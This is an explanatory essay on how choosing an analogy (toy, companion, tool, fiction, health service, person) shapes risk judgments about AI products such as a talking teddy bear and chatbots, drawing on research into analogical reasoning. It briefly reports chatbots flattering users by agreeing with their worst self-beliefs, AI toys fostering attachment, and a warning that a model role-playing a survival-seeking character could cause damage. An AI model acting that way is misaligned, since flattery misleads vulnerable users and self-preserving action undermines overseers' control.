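# How the choice of analogy shapes judgments about the risks of new AI products

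## Why new AI products are judged by comparison

Judging a technology by analogy means estimating what a new product will do from what a similar, older one has done. People often judge artificial intelligence (AI) products this way because the products reach the public long before anyone has measured the harm they cause. A parent will worry about wrong answers if they think of a chatbot as a search engine, but about dependence if they think of it as a friend. Regulators and courts also reason by analogy when they decide which rules cover a product.

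An imaginary teddy bear for four-year-olds has a microphone, a speaker and an internet connection to a large language model (LLM), an AI system trained on text to produce language. Nobody recorded the bear's lines in advance, so it can talk about anything, and its software keeps a memory of earlier conversations. On Monday a child tells the bear that she doesn't like the new baby. On Thursday the LLM generates a question about the baby, and she hears it in the bear's voice.

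Someone who thinks of an AI teddy bear as a toy will check whether its eyes come off and what it is stuffed with. Toy standards grew out of how children play, as the trial lawyer Madeline Pendley wrote in *Leave the AI teddy bear in the cart this Black Friday* (2026). They limit the size of parts because small children put things in their mouths, and they cover materials because children chew on toys and sleep with them. A bear that passes these checks counts as safe, whatever else it does.

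For someone who thinks of the software as a companion, the problem is what happened on Thursday, when it returned to a painful subject much as a friend would. A child may grow attached to software that does that. Common Sense Media, an American group that reviews media and technology for families, judged real AI toys in a similar way when it warned that they create emotional attachment by design.

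Someone else sees the talking bear as a voice assistant, like a kitchen smart speaker, and wants to know where its recordings are now. Brookings' *What happens when the toy talks back* lists privacy first among the concerns and cites tests of four devices by the consumer group U.S. PIRG Education Fund. One device kept recording for ten seconds after the user stopped speaking, and another recorded all the time. On this view, the bear could be unsafe even if the child loved it and never had a bad experience with it.

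These people have the same facts, and each has noticed a real feature of the bear. It has a plush body, keeps up a relationship and records speech. They disagree about which of these features they should judge it by.

### Why comparison is hard to avoid

The bear has no injury record. In the United States, the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) estimates injuries from a sample of hospital emergency departments, and staff sort the cases by product code. *Toy-Related Deaths and Injuries* (Bragg, 2024), a CPSC staff report on the year 2023, lists the codes for toys. Pogo sticks, kites and clacker balls each have a code, and dolls, plush toys and action figures share one, but there is no code for toys that talk or connect to the internet.

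A toy that fits no other category is likely to be coded as "Toys, Not Elsewhere Classified", where a new hazard can be hard to see. Estimated injuries under that code rose from 6,100 in 2019 to 14,800 in 2023. Bragg and her colleagues had to read individual case narratives to learn which toys were involved in the 2023 injuries, and found that about 41 percent involved water beads. Emergency doctors can diagnose the harm water beads do, but a child upset by a conversation would probably never be counted, because the leading diagnoses in the toy data are all physical, such as cuts, fractures and swallowed objects. A lack of recorded injuries from the talking bear would therefore be weak evidence about the harm that worries people who see it as a companion.

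Other records exist, including reports of harm from AI logged by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). The OECD's *AI Toys for Children Found to Cause Harmful and Inappropriate Interactions* (2026) classes the toys as an "incident", its term for actual harm, rather than a hazard. An AI system wrote the entry's text, and the label is based on a report on what the toys had told children and what data they had collected. Common Sense Media found that 27 percent of the AI toy outputs in its assessment were inappropriate for children, but this figure doesn't measure how often such outputs harm a child. Two US senators complained about the lack of research on the toys' effects in a letter reported by The Independent.

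Rules also vary by type of product, so deciding what the bear is partly determines which agency is responsible for it. The Consumer Product Safety Commission told senators in February 2026 that it had no authority to evaluate psychological harm from toys, according to a law firm's account on Conventus Law. In a 2026 letter, Senator Gillibrand's office asked the Federal Trade Commission to act on the toys' marketing and their use of children's data.

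What people call a technology also affects which disciplines work on it and what tools they bring, as Matthijs Maas, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, argued in *AI is Like…* (2023). An engineer who tests seams has no method for testing a child's friendship with a talking toy, and a child psychologist may never think about where the toy's recordings go. Maas adds that comparison has a practical use in law, because extending an existing statute to a new case is often easier than renegotiating the compromises behind it.

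People outside these professions also make comparisons, partly because many struggle to describe what they think of AI, especially if they have rarely used it. *From tools to thieves* (2025) therefore asked participants in an online study for metaphors instead of relying on ordinary survey questions.

The Regulatory Review's *Why Metaphors Matter in AI Law and Policy* reads Maas's work as saying that regulators and courts have little choice but to compare AI to earlier technologies. Critics of this habit tend to use comparisons too. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) grants that institutions normally learn by analogy, but argues that inherited categories no longer match how companies build and deploy AI. It proposes another comparison instead, treating AI as a "societal actor" alongside states, firms and individuals.

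### The terms, applied to the bear

An *analogy* is a comparison that uses known likenesses between two things to suggest that they share a further feature. The familiar thing is the *source case* and the new thing is the *target case*. (Philosophers usually write "source domain" and "target domain", as in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013).) Suppose the source case is an ordinary teddy bear and the target case is the talking bear. Both are soft, come from a toy shop and sit on the bed. Someone might reason that because parents can safely leave an ordinary bear with a child overnight, they can safely leave the talking bear with her too. The likenesses lend this conclusion some support at best.

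A *metaphor* implies a comparison between unlike things without setting out any argument. For example, a shopper who reads "your child's new best friend" on the bear's box may come away thinking that the bear is kind or can keep a secret. Maas uses "metaphor" and "analogy" more or less interchangeably because people seem to process them in similar ways. The distinction is worth keeping for judgments of risk, because a sceptical parent can object to a step in the overnight argument but will find nothing as definite to object to in the words on the box.

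A *framing effect* is a change in judgment caused by how something is described when the facts given are the same. Suppose two groups of parents receive the same fact sheet about the bear, headed "talking plush toy" for the first group and "AI companion" for the second. If the second group rates the bear as more dangerous, the difference is a framing effect. Such effects can be real but modest. Maas cites a 2011 study in which most people favoured law-and-order policies whether they read of crime as a "beast" or a "virus", but the majority was smaller in the virus group, which gave more weight to measures in the style of public health.

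A *reference class* is the group of past cases people use to estimate what a new case will do. A *base rate* is how often an outcome, such as an injury, occurs in that group. If the bear's reference class is toys, the CPSC figures for 2024 give an estimated 87,156 injuries treated in emergency departments among children under five, or 472.7 per 100,000 children. If the bear is instead classed with voice assistants, the nearest category in the same tables is "sound recording equipment", with an estimated 3,560 injuries in that age group, or 19.3 per 100,000.

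The label that sounds more reassuring therefore brings a base rate about 24 times as high. Calling the bear a recorder doesn't make it safer, though. The rates are per child in the population, not per child who uses the product, and small children spend far more time with toys than with recording equipment. Both figures also leave out any effects of conversation, and the tables have no row for companions.

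Comparing the talking bear with stuffed animals, a narrower class, helps with part of the problem. Bragg lists three reported deaths of children involving stuffed animals from 2021 to 2023, all from positional asphyxia, in which a child's position stops them from breathing. Those deaths are directly relevant to the bear's body, which is like any other stuffed animal's, but not to Monday's confession or Thursday's question.

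An analogy and a reference class can thus start from the same word but serve different purposes. An analogy needs only one source case, and the person using it has to judge whether the similarities are relevant to the harm. The result tends to be a kind of danger, such as choking or dependence. A reference class needs many cases with known outcomes, from which a person can calculate how often injuries happen without understanding why any of them did.

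The choice of analogy often determines which data people use to judge a product's risks. A safety officer who has decided that an AI teddy bear is a toy will consult the toy injury tables. The available data can also influence the analogy, since an agency with good data on toys and none on companions has a reason to treat the bear as a toy. An official might even agree that the bear is mostly a companion and still quote the toy figures, because no others exist. Those figures would be accurate but easy to misread, because they cover cuts and swallowed parts when the worry was about attachment.

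### Maas's 55 analogies

Maas collected 55 comparisons for AI as a whole from expert, policy and public debate, far more than the handful people might make for a teddy bear. He sorted them into five groups and noted what each one tends to bring to a policymaker's attention.

| What the comparison is about | Example | What it brings to attention |
|---|---|---|
| What AI is | Black box | Opacity, weak accountability, loss of human understanding and control |
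| How AI works | Pattern-matcher ("autocomplete on steroids") | Bias, and a mimicry of intelligence without true understanding |
| How people relate to AI | Animal | Possible protection from abuse, and who answers for the damage it does |
| What AI is used for | Companion | Privacy, deception, too much trust, human dignity |
| What effects AI has | Societal pollutant | Damage to the quality and reliability of information online |

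All five examples could describe the LLM inside the bear, but each would lead an investigator to check something different. An investigator who thinks of it as a pattern-matcher would check what it learned from its training text, while one who thinks of it as a companion would watch the child. "Toy" is not among the 55, presumably because the survey covers AI in general and few people call the whole field a toy. The closest entry for a regulator is AI as a product. Maas is wary of that analogy because it makes AI look like an easy fit for product safety law, which may miss risks that arise during development and effects on fundamental rights that are hard to describe as consumer harms. A product test also examines the bear as sold, but the manufacturer can change the software afterward. Pendley warned that a bear bought in November may be a substantially different product by February.

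Maas's survey has limits as evidence. He does not present his catalogue as exhaustive, and the policy implications are his own reading, backed by examples, of where each comparison leads. He did not measure whether people who hear "black box" go on to ask for more accountability. The survey also stops in 2023. Making Science Public's *AI metaphor studies* (2025), an overview of later work, points to newer classifications, including one by Inie, Zukerman and Bender that separates eight kinds of anthropomorphism, the habit of attributing human features such as feelings or intentions to nonhuman things.

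Maas also holds that an analogy cannot really be "wrong", only more tenuous or less suitable for some purpose. That seems fair for a slogan or a research programme, but it is harder to accept when someone uses an analogy to estimate danger. A parent who concludes from "it's a toy" that the bear will not distress her child has made a prediction that could be wrong.

A comparison can be useful even if it doesn't hold up. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) makes this point about the much-disputed analogy between AI and nuclear technology, noting that we learn something when we find that a successful nuclear policy would probably not work for AI because the two differ. Comparing the bear to ordinary toys can help in the same way. A parent who asks what makes ordinary toys safe to leave with a child can discover that part of the answer is that they don't reply. A parent who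 just thinks "toy" and buys the bear learns nothing about the risk, because the comparison has replaced a judgment instead of informing one.

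## How a comparison comes to mind and carries a conclusion

A parent who sees the talking bear in a shop and thinks "toy" has probably not weighed several possibilities first. Psychologists divide this kind of thinking into steps, which Gentner (2025) lists in *Analogy* as retrieval, or recalling a familiar case; mapping, or matching its parts to parts of the new one and drawing inferences; and evaluation, or judging the match and the inferences. A person can go wrong at any step. She may reason carefully from a badly chosen source case, or recall a good one and draw the wrong inference from it.

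### Recalling a source case

Gick and Holyoak (1980), in *Analogical Problem Solving*, gave students a hard medical puzzle. A doctor has rays that can destroy a patient's tumour, but rays strong enough to do so will also destroy the healthy tissue they pass through. The answer is to aim several weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumour. Some students first read about a general who wanted to capture a fortress. The roads to it were laid with mines that a whole army would set off, so he divided his men into small groups and sent them down all the roads at once.

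In one experiment, 76 percent of readers who were told that the story might contain a hint worked out at least part of the doctor's solution, compared with 8 percent of students who had no story. *Analogical Reasoning* (Gentner and Smith, 2012) reports that about 10 percent of people solved the puzzle unaided, about 30 percent after reading the story, and around 90 percent when someone also suggested using it. Bauernschmidt later replicated the benefit of a hint in *Analogical problem solving and prospective memory*. Most of those who failed without a hint still had the story in memory but didn't think of it, presumably because a fortress looks nothing like a tumour.

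Gentner, Rattermann and Forbus (1993), in *The Roles of Similarity in Transfer*, tested which kind of similarity brings an earlier case to mind. Participants read a large set of stories, then later read a second set and wrote down any of the original stories that came to mind. Some of the new stories had the same sorts of characters and objects as an old one, while others had the same chain of causes with different characters. Participants mostly recalled stories with similar characters and objects. But when asked how well conclusions from one story would hold in the other, they gave ratings that depended on the shared chain of causes, so they were recalling stories they would have rated as poor guides.

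Surface similarity can make people's reasoning worse as well as fail to improve it. Gentner and colleagues describe a study by Brian Ross, who taught students principles of probability through short stories, such as one about a drunk and his keys. Compared with test problems that had unfamiliar story lines, students did better when a familiar story line went with the right principle and worse when it went with the wrong one.

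Other researchers objected that memorising stories in a laboratory is unlike ordinary thinking, and found that people produce many more deep analogies when they want to persuade someone. Critics replied that those people might have been inventing analogies rather than remembering them. Gentner reports a study by Trench and Minervino that addressed both objections by using popular films participants had already seen, such as *Jurassic Park*. Participants had to argue a point about a new situation with the same underlying structure as a film. When the situation also resembled the film on the surface, 70 percent recalled and used it, compared with 30 percent when the situation looked different. So people can recall a case by its structure alone, but they do so much less often than when the surface details match too.

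Recalling cases by appearance usually serves people well in everyday life, since things that look alike tend to work alike. The talking bear is an exception because it looks like a stuffed toy, and nothing on the shelf shows that its software stores conversations and generates replies. People with expertise in a field get better at recalling cases by structure, so a child psychologist or a software engineer might think of something other than a toy. None of these experiments used AI products, so we can only guess how often experts would do this with the bear.

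### Who supplies the first category

A shopper may not need to search her memory, because the packaging already identifies the product. Moreau, Markman and Lehmann (2001), in *What Is It?*, tested the effect of such cues with a digital camera, a product that none of the 40 students in a pretest had ever seen or used. They showed 128 other students an advertisement with the same picture and main text but one of two headlines, either that the device worked like a camera or that it worked like a scanner. Students then marked on the plan of an electronics shop where they would look for it first. Of those who saw the camera headline, 74 percent chose the camera department, compared with 32 percent of those who saw the scanner headline.

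Some of the students saw both versions of the advertisement before marking the plan, so only the order differed. The first version had more influence than the second, with 59 percent of those who saw the camera version first choosing the camera department, against 35 percent of those who saw the scanner version first. Moreau and colleagues suggest that once people have used one category to fill in their picture of a new product, they have trouble finding anything in it that matches another category.

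Students also picked one of three prints of a flowering tree, in low, medium or high resolution, to show the quality they expected from the device. Among students who had seen both versions, those who placed the device among the cameras averaged 1.79 on a scale from 1 to 3, and those who placed it among computer accessories averaged 1.41. Students who expected higher quality also tended to like the product more. This evidence is weaker than the shop plan result because the students had sorted themselves into the two groups.

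In a second experiment, with 83 students, the advertisements specified what each comparison covered. The device was like a camera in how you took pictures and like a scanner in how you processed them. Among students who saw both advertisements, the first one's effect on where they looked was no longer statistically significant. The smaller sample may explain this, since the gap was slightly wider than before (57 against 31 percent). The students' expectations are stronger evidence that a second comparison could still influence them if they knew what it was supposed to cover. Those who chose a department after one advertisement and then saw the other expected nearly the same picture quality whichever department they had chosen (1.55 and 1.50).

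The study concerned one product and measured picture quality, so it can't show that a first label changes how dangerous people think something is. It does show that a label can determine which familiar category people compare a product with, and sellers are in a good position to provide that label. Moreau and colleagues advise firms that they can choose a category to raise expectations, and note that a shopper in the camera department will compare the price with those of other cameras. They also warn against raising expectations so far that customers are disappointed. That gives a firm a reason to be careful only about faults that customers will notice, such as a torn seam on a toy bear, and not about those they may miss, such as what the bear says to a child at bedtime.

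Design can supply a category without any words. If the manufacturer put the bear's microphone, speaker and software in a grey plastic box, a parent would probably think of a smart speaker and might hesitate to put it in a child's bed. With fur and ears, the same parts look like something that belongs there. In UT Austin's *Psychology Professor Discusses New Product Identity and Associations in N.Y. Times* (2009), Arthur Markman, who co-wrote the camera study, explains that people rely on a category to judge when and how to use a new item, as well as which features to expect. Parents are used to letting children play with toys alone, so a manufacturer that sells the bear as a toy benefits from that habit, even if no one at the company has thought about it.

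Sellers' comparisons don't always work. The inventor of the Segway, a two-wheeled electric vehicle, said it would do for city dwellers what Henry Ford had done for rural America, but consumers struggled to understand what it was, according to the Stanford Graduate School of Business. Opponents can also offer their own comparisons. Gentner and Smith describe an online argument from 2002, after a US judge ordered Microsoft to include another company's software, Sun's version of Java, with Windows. One writer asked whether every six-pack of Coke should have to include a can of Pepsi. Another answered that if Ford had a monopoly on cars, nobody would let it sell them with only Ford radios and tyres. The soft drink comparison leaves out the monopoly, which is the main point of the car comparison.

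### Mapping: which features carry over

Gentner's *Structure-Mapping* (1983) gives the most influential account of how people match two cases. She starts from the fact that a good analogy can connect things with few features in common. A battery is like a reservoir because both store energy and release it to power something. The analogy is equally good whether or not they have similar shapes.

Gentner therefore separates attributes from relations. An attribute belongs to a single object, as in YELLOW(sun). A relation connects two or more objects, as in REVOLVES AROUND(planet, sun). A higher-order relation connects other relations, for example when the sun's attraction causes the planet to revolve:

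CAUSE[ATTRACTS(sun, planet), REVOLVES AROUND(planet, sun)]

To understand the claim that an atom is like the solar system, a person pairs the nucleus with the sun and the electrons with the planets. She drops the objects' attributes, such as the sun's yellow color, and tries to keep the relations between them. If a relation holds between two objects in the source case (the solar system), she supposes that it also holds between their partners in the target case (the atom).

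People who draw an analogy carry over only some of what they know. The sun is both hotter and more massive than the planets, but people who compare it to a nucleus carry over only the greater mass. Gentner explains this with a principle she calls *systematicity*: people prefer relations that belong to a connected system. Mass, distance, attraction and orbit constrain one another, so a planet more massive than the sun would no longer circle it. The sun's heat has no role in that system, so people leave it out.

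People can draw a conclusion from a comparison when the system of relations is complete in the source case but has a gap in the target case. Gentner and Smith illustrate this by comparing carbon dioxide in the atmosphere to water in a bathtub. The water level falls only if more drains out than flows in. Someone who has matched inflow to emissions and the drain to removal can infer that carbon dioxide will fall only if removal exceeds emissions. She won't infer that bubble bath would improve the atmosphere, because the bubbles aren't connected to anything she has matched.

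When a child talks to an ordinary doll, the doll can't answer, so the child usually makes up both sides of the conversation. The doll therefore never brings up anything the child hasn't already thought of. A parent who sees a child chatting to the talking bear can match the first step in this chain and fill in the rest from memory, concluding that nothing upsetting will come of it. Unless the parent stops to consider that the bear answers back, which breaks the chain, the conclusion will feel like something she already knew.

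People can carry over bad ideas from one problem to another, as well as good ones. Gick and Holyoak asked some students to solve the fortress problem themselves before they saw the medical one. Of the 24 who suggested sending groups of soldiers one after another down a single road, 10 went on to suggest spreading the doctor's rays over time, compared with 3 of the other 21. This wouldn't work, because the rays would affect healthy tissue just as much as the tumour. The students had to write down every idea they considered, so some may not have believed this one would work.

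A source case can also keep people from thinking of other ideas. In the experiment with the 76 percent success rate, 28 percent of the students who read no story suggested protecting the healthy tissue or making it less sensitive, compared with 2 percent of those who read the fortress story. This did little harm because the story pointed to the right answer. But an inspector who has begun to think about a talking bear's choking hazards could be just as slow to think of its other dangers, which might be more important.

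### The talking bear and an ordinary doll

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Mary Hesse set out analogies in tables with one column for each case. The tables can include differences that a parent may overlook. Known similarities form the *positive analogy* and known differences the *negative analogy*, terms from a 1921 book by the economist John Maynard Keynes. The *neutral analogy* contains features of the source case that nobody has yet checked in the target case. The conclusion comes from this last group, because nobody would need to infer it if it had already been checked.

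| | Ordinary doll (source case) | Talking bear (target case) |
|---|---|---|
| Positive analogy | Soft body | Soft body |
| Positive analogy | Child talks to it | Child talks to it |
| Positive analogy | Child takes it to bed | Child takes it to bed |
| Negative analogy | Child makes up its side of a conversation | LLM generates its side |
| Negative analogy | Keeps no record of what the child says | Software stores earlier conversations |
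| Negative analogy | Stays as it was when bought | Manufacturer can change the software |
| Neutral analogy | Child knows that its feelings are pretend | Unknown |
| Neutral analogy | Child can do without it for a week | Unknown |
| Conclusion at issue | Safe to leave with a four-year-old overnight | Also safe? |

Hesse called the similarities and differences between the columns *horizontal* relations. She called the connections within a column, such as the link between a doll's soft body and the lack of bruises, *vertical* relations. Much of the philosophical debate about analogy is over which kind of relation matters more.

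### Why counting likenesses fails

The table lists three likenesses and three differences. A salesperson could easily add more likenesses, such as that both toys have two ears, a stitched nose and a washing label. John Stuart Mill thought that every resemblance adds some probability to the conclusion unless we know it to be irrelevant. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers a similar rule, in which support for a conclusion rises with the number of known likenesses and falls with the number of known differences. It rejects the rule because it would justify far too much.

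Its counterexample comes from the philosopher Peter Achinstein. It compares swans with line segments, matching "has the same colour as" for swans to "has the same length as" for lines. The two relations have the same logical properties. Every swan has the same colour as itself. If one swan matches a second, the second matches the first, and if the second also matches a third, so does the first. The same is true of lines and their lengths. Swans of the same colour are often found in groups. Under the rule, this would be some support for the absurd idea that lines of the same length also gather in groups.

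Looking for a deeper match in structure, which Gentner says people do, doesn't fully solve the problem. Some scientists have taken the microbes in Antarctica's frozen lakes as a sign that simple life might exist on Mars. Mars today matches Antarctica more closely than the warmer Mars of 3.5 billion years ago did. But cold makes life less likely, so the closer match gives weaker support to the conclusion.

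One such similarity in the table is that children take both the doll and the bear to bed. This sounds reassuring because it does no harm with a doll. But a four-year-old who takes the bear to bed may talk with an LLM when no adult is listening, so in this respect the bear's similarity to a doll makes it less safe.

### Hesse's conditions and Bartha's model

Hesse thought that an analogy should satisfy two conditions about causes. Her *causal condition* requires the known similarities to be causally connected, in the source case, to the feature someone wants to carry over. Her *no-essential-difference condition* requires that the known differences not include any property or cause that is essential in the source case. She also required observable similarities, a condition the encyclopedia rejects as too strict because mathematicians use analogies without them.

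Under these conditions, comparing the bear to a doll can support a conclusion about its physical safety, but not about the safety of what it says. A doll doesn't choke a child if its parts are firmly attached and too large to swallow, and its softness keeps it from cutting her. If the bear's body is made the same way, it should be safe for the same reasons. But a soft body doesn't affect whether a child hears something upsetting. A doll is safe in that respect because it produces no speech of its own, while the bear does.

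Both conditions have drawn objections. The encyclopedia gives the example of Benjamin Franklin, who listed twelve features that lightning shared with electricity in the laboratory and predicted that pointed metal rods would attract lightning too. His analogy was a good one, even though he knew of no causal link between the twelve features and the attraction. Whether a difference is essential also depends on the conclusion, so it is no use asking whether dolls and talking bears are "essentially" alike. The bear's voice is irrelevant to a conclusion about choking but decisive for one about distress.

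The philosopher Paul Bartha built his *articulation model* partly to fix these problems. In *Norton's material theory of analogy* (2020), he describes it as a conversation between an advocate of an analogy and a polite but moderately sceptical critic. The advocate must first state clearly what connects the likenesses to the conclusion in the source case, which Bartha calls the *prior association*. This can be a cause, an explanation, a statistical link or a mathematical proof. There must then be a *potential for generalization*, meaning no compelling reason to deny that the same connection could hold in the target case.

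The advocate lists the critical factors, which are the features of the source case that play an essential part in the connection. The analogy passes if at least one of these factors is known to have a counterpart in the target case and none is known to lack one. The advocate ignores features that play no part in the connection, like the washing label.

Suppose the advocate says that the bear won't choke a child. That depends mainly on the size of the parts and how firmly they are attached, and a laboratory can check both. The critic might add that a doll has no electronics, and that if the bear runs on a battery, someone should find out whether a child can get at it. This is a sensible argument about a physical risk, though the battery question remains open.

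The advocate has a much weaker case for claiming that the bear won't say anything upsetting. A doll doesn't because the child supplies its words, and everyone knows that the child doesn't supply the bear's. The analogy therefore fails, and generations of experience with dolls are no evidence about whether the bear will upset a child. The manufacturer may answer that a filter blocks upsetting replies, and perhaps it does, but then the argument depends on how well the filter works and no longer on the comparison with dolls.

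Passing Bartha's test makes a conclusion plausible only in the sense that it deserves investigation. An analogy can pass even when nobody knows whether a critical factor is present in the target case. That is reasonable in science, where the next step is an experiment, but it is a poor standard for deciding what a child can sleep with tonight, because the less people know about a product, the fewer critical differences a critic can point to.

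### Norton's objection and Bartha's reply

John Norton, a philosopher of science, thinks the search for a general test is a mistake. In *The Material Theory of Induction*, he compares analogy with deductive logic, where anyone can infer B from "if A then B" and "A", whatever A and B stand for. No rule for analogies has ever worked for every subject like that. Philosophers keep adding conditions to rule out bad analogies, but people always have to judge some part by intuition. Norton also argues that Bartha's model leads to a regress, because a fully formal theory of analogy would also need formal rules for every causal, explanatory or statistical connection that an advocate might use.

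Norton holds that an analogy is always justified by some particular fact about the two cases, which he calls the *fact of analogy*. His simplest example is Galileo's discovery of mountains on the moon. Through his telescope, Galileo saw bright points ahead of the advancing edge of sunlight, which grew until they joined it, just as the sun lights up mountain peaks on earth before it reaches the plains. According to Norton, the resemblance to the earth contributes very little to the inference, and Galileo could just as well have compared the moon to a face turning toward a lantern. The inference depends on the fact that the dark patches on the moon are shadows cast by straight rays of sunlight. From this, simple geometry shows that the points are high ground, and Galileo calculated that some of it rose four miles.

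Norton adds that scientists run tests to find out how good an analogy is. In the 1930s physicists began to treat the atomic nucleus as a drop of liquid. In a later textbook, John Blatt and Victor Weisskopf listed similarities and differences between the two but did not weigh them against each other. Instead, they worked out what the comparison predicted and checked the predictions against measurements. The predictions were poor for the energy levels of excited nuclei and good for the point at which a nucleus becomes likely to split.

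On Norton's view, a parent who wants to know whether the bear's eyes will come off needs a fact about stitching and force that applies to both dolls and bears. To learn what the bear will say, she needs facts about its software. Once she has these facts, comparing the bear to a doll only helps her describe what she already knows.

Bartha, responding to a version of the book that Norton had posted in 2018, agrees that there is no universal rule and says he never meant to offer one. He thinks Norton sets the standard too high and doesn't apply it to his own theory, because Norton tells people to find the fact of analogy but gives no procedure for finding it. Bartha therefore thinks loose guidance should be enough for his theory too.

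His main objection is that people often use an analogy before they know of any such fact. For example, the square has the largest area of all rectangles with a given perimeter, which makes it plausible that the cube has the largest volume of all boxes whose edges add up to a given length. To judge this analogy, Bartha looks at the proof for rectangles. Two adjacent sides add up to a constant c, so if one side is x, the area is x(c − x), which is largest when x = c/2 and the sides are equal. Boxes have a similar formula for volume, and a similar method finds its maximum, so the conjecture is worth pursuing. Mathematicians later reach a general theorem that covers both cases, but they don't need it to see that the analogy is promising.

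Bartha makes the same point about nineteenth-century physicists who thought the light given off by atoms might behave like the sound of a tuning fork, and so looked for whole-number ratios between its frequencies. They were wrong, but the search was reasonable at the time, even though only the analogy supported it. Norton's theory would give them no justification for trying.

People usually have to judge new AI products at this early stage, so Bartha's questions are more useful to a parent or an inspector than an instruction to find the relevant fact. But Norton is right that someone then has to find out what the bear says to children, and learning more about dolls won't help with that.

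## Tool, companion, fiction or person: how the comparison decides what counts as harm

People can use Bartha's questions to test a conclusion such as "the bear won't choke a child", but they often think of choking only because they have compared the bear with a doll. Adults' use of ordinary chatbots is a good example of how a comparison can influence which harms people consider, because people disagree so widely about what a chatbot is like.

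Suppose a man who lives alone uses a general-purpose chatbot to write emails to his landlord. One evening he mentions his divorce and gets a kind reply. By spring he is talking to the chatbot for an hour most nights. In *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) argue that emotional support from AI commonly begins this way, during a task unrelated to feelings.

Two people who know all this about the man can still disagree about whether the chatbot has harmed him. The analogy each of them uses affects which harms they look for, what evidence they ask for and whom they hold responsible. It also gives them a *default verdict*, the conclusion they reach when there is little evidence either way. People often judge new products by this default.

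| The chatbot is like | Harms people look for | Evidence they ask for | Whom they hold responsible | Default verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A tool | Wrong answers, misuse, lost skills | Error rates on real tasks | The user, unless the product is faulty | Allow it |
| A companion | Dependence, less time with people, grief if it changes | Studies that follow users for months | The company that shapes the relationship | Allow it, but watch lonely users |
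| Interactive fiction | Mistaking the story for fact | Whether users know it is invented | The user, as reader and co-writer | Leave adults alone |
| A health service | Bad advice, missed crises, worse symptoms | Controlled trials that also record side effects | The provider | Hold it back until trials show it is safe |
| A person | Cruelty to the chatbot itself | Signs of consciousness or feeling | Users and the developer | Disputed |

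These are tendencies, and someone who thinks of a chatbot as a tool can still ask for a controlled trial. One person can also hold two comparisons at once. Gulay, Picco and colleagues (2025), in *Relational Dissonance in Human-AI Interactions*, ran workshops in which 22 qualitative researchers used chatbots to summarise invented interview transcripts. The way the researchers described a chatbot often differed from how they treated it in conversation, where one they called a tool could take on a social role.

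### Tool or companion

The simplest argument for calling chatbots tools is that most people use them for practical things. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of more than 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations in which relationships and personal reflection came up in only 1.9 percent of messages. In an OpenAI survey of 4,076 ChatGPT users, only a minority considered it a "friend", even among the heaviest users of its voice mode (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*).

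In *Tool or Companion?*, Maurich Novelli, Shergill and Teixeira (2026) make a stronger case. They think people should treat chatbots mainly as tools because treating them as companions is both mistaken and risky. A man may tell a chatbot about his divorce, but it has nothing of its own to confide and can't be held to account for its replies. Developers also train models on human ratings that favour warm, agreeable answers, so a chatbot may agree with a user's worst ideas about himself. Maurich Novelli and her colleagues identify these harms by comparing the chatbot to a companion, since people don't worry about confiding too much in a tool, and then recommend the tool comparison as a remedy.

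People who defend chatbot companionship can point to studies in which chatbots reduced loneliness or helped users feel heard. Shi and colleagues worry about dependence, but they also explain why people turn to chatbots. Friends are asleep or busy late at night, and even when friends are free, people may fear embarrassing themselves or being a burden. Users often rate a chatbot's replies as more supportive than a human's.

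The companion comparison also includes a harm that the tool comparison leaves out. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) describes research by Laestadius and colleagues on users of Replika, a companion chatbot. Some reported intense feelings of loss when the company suddenly altered the chatbot or ended the relationship. Someone who thinks of Replika as a tool will see a software update, while someone who thinks of it as a companion will ask whether the company owed those users a warning.

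### Fiction or health service

Some chatbots are openly fictional. Character.AI, for example, lets users talk to invented characters, and many adults use it to role-play. In *Role play with large language models* (2023), Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds extended the idea to all LLM chatbots, arguing that an LLM in conversation is best understood as playing a character. On this view, the kind reply about the divorce is a line that suits a kind character, and the man can enjoy it as he might enjoy a novel, without believing anything false. Adults may read whatever upsetting novels they like, so the default is to leave adult chatbot users alone too.

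This works better for a dragon-slaying story than for the man, whose divorce is real and who may act on what he reads. Shanahan and his co-authors saw a version of this problem, warning that a model playing a character who wants to survive could do as much damage as a human who wants to survive, if it had the means to act.

The health comparison starts from what people use the product for. Shi and colleagues cite a nationally representative American survey in which around 25 percent of users said they had turned to AI for emotional support. On this argument, if people bring their distress to a chatbot, it should be tested like anything else offered for distress, however it is marketed. Shi and colleagues want regulation to follow the same principle and depend on what systems do in practice, so that it covers more than the products sold as companions.

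Of the five comparisons, this one requires the strongest evidence, and its default protects the people least able to protect themselves. But withholding a treatment can also do harm. If the man has no therapist and his friends are asleep, he may have nobody to turn to except an untested chatbot.

### Person or animal

Someone who compares the chatbot to a person may worry about the chatbot as well as the man. Maas's list of analogies distinguishes a *moral agent*, which can do wrong, from a *moral patient*, which can be wronged. The recent dispute is mostly about whether chatbots are moral patients.

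In October 2026 Anthropic announced a ban, effective 12 November, on "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" toward its Claude models. CBS News' *Anthropic bars "abusive or cruel" behavior toward its Claude AI model* quotes the company as saying that the ban covers only extreme cases. Goa (2026) explains in *Anthropic Bans Cruelty to Claude, Still Won’t Say What It Protects* that users can still lose their temper with Claude, test it for research or write dark stories with it. The last exemption applies the fiction comparison within a rule that otherwise resembles one about persons, so a torture scene counts as a story but months of pointless abuse may not.

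Business Standard's *Can AI 'feel' pain?* (2026) reports that Anthropic has said it is highly uncertain whether its models have moral status. The company hasn't concluded that Claude is a person. Goa reports that the researcher Kyle Fish put the chance of consciousness at 15 percent in 2025, and that a later model, Claude Opus 4.6, produced an estimate of 15 to 20 percent for itself. The model's estimate is weak evidence, because it learned to talk about minds from text written by people who have them.

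The best argument for forbidding pointless abuse of Claude by default holds even if Claude probably can't suffer. Such abuse has little value, so a ban takes away almost nothing if Claude feels nothing, and prevents something bad if Claude can suffer. The same reasoning wouldn't so easily justify a protection that required people to give up something valuable.

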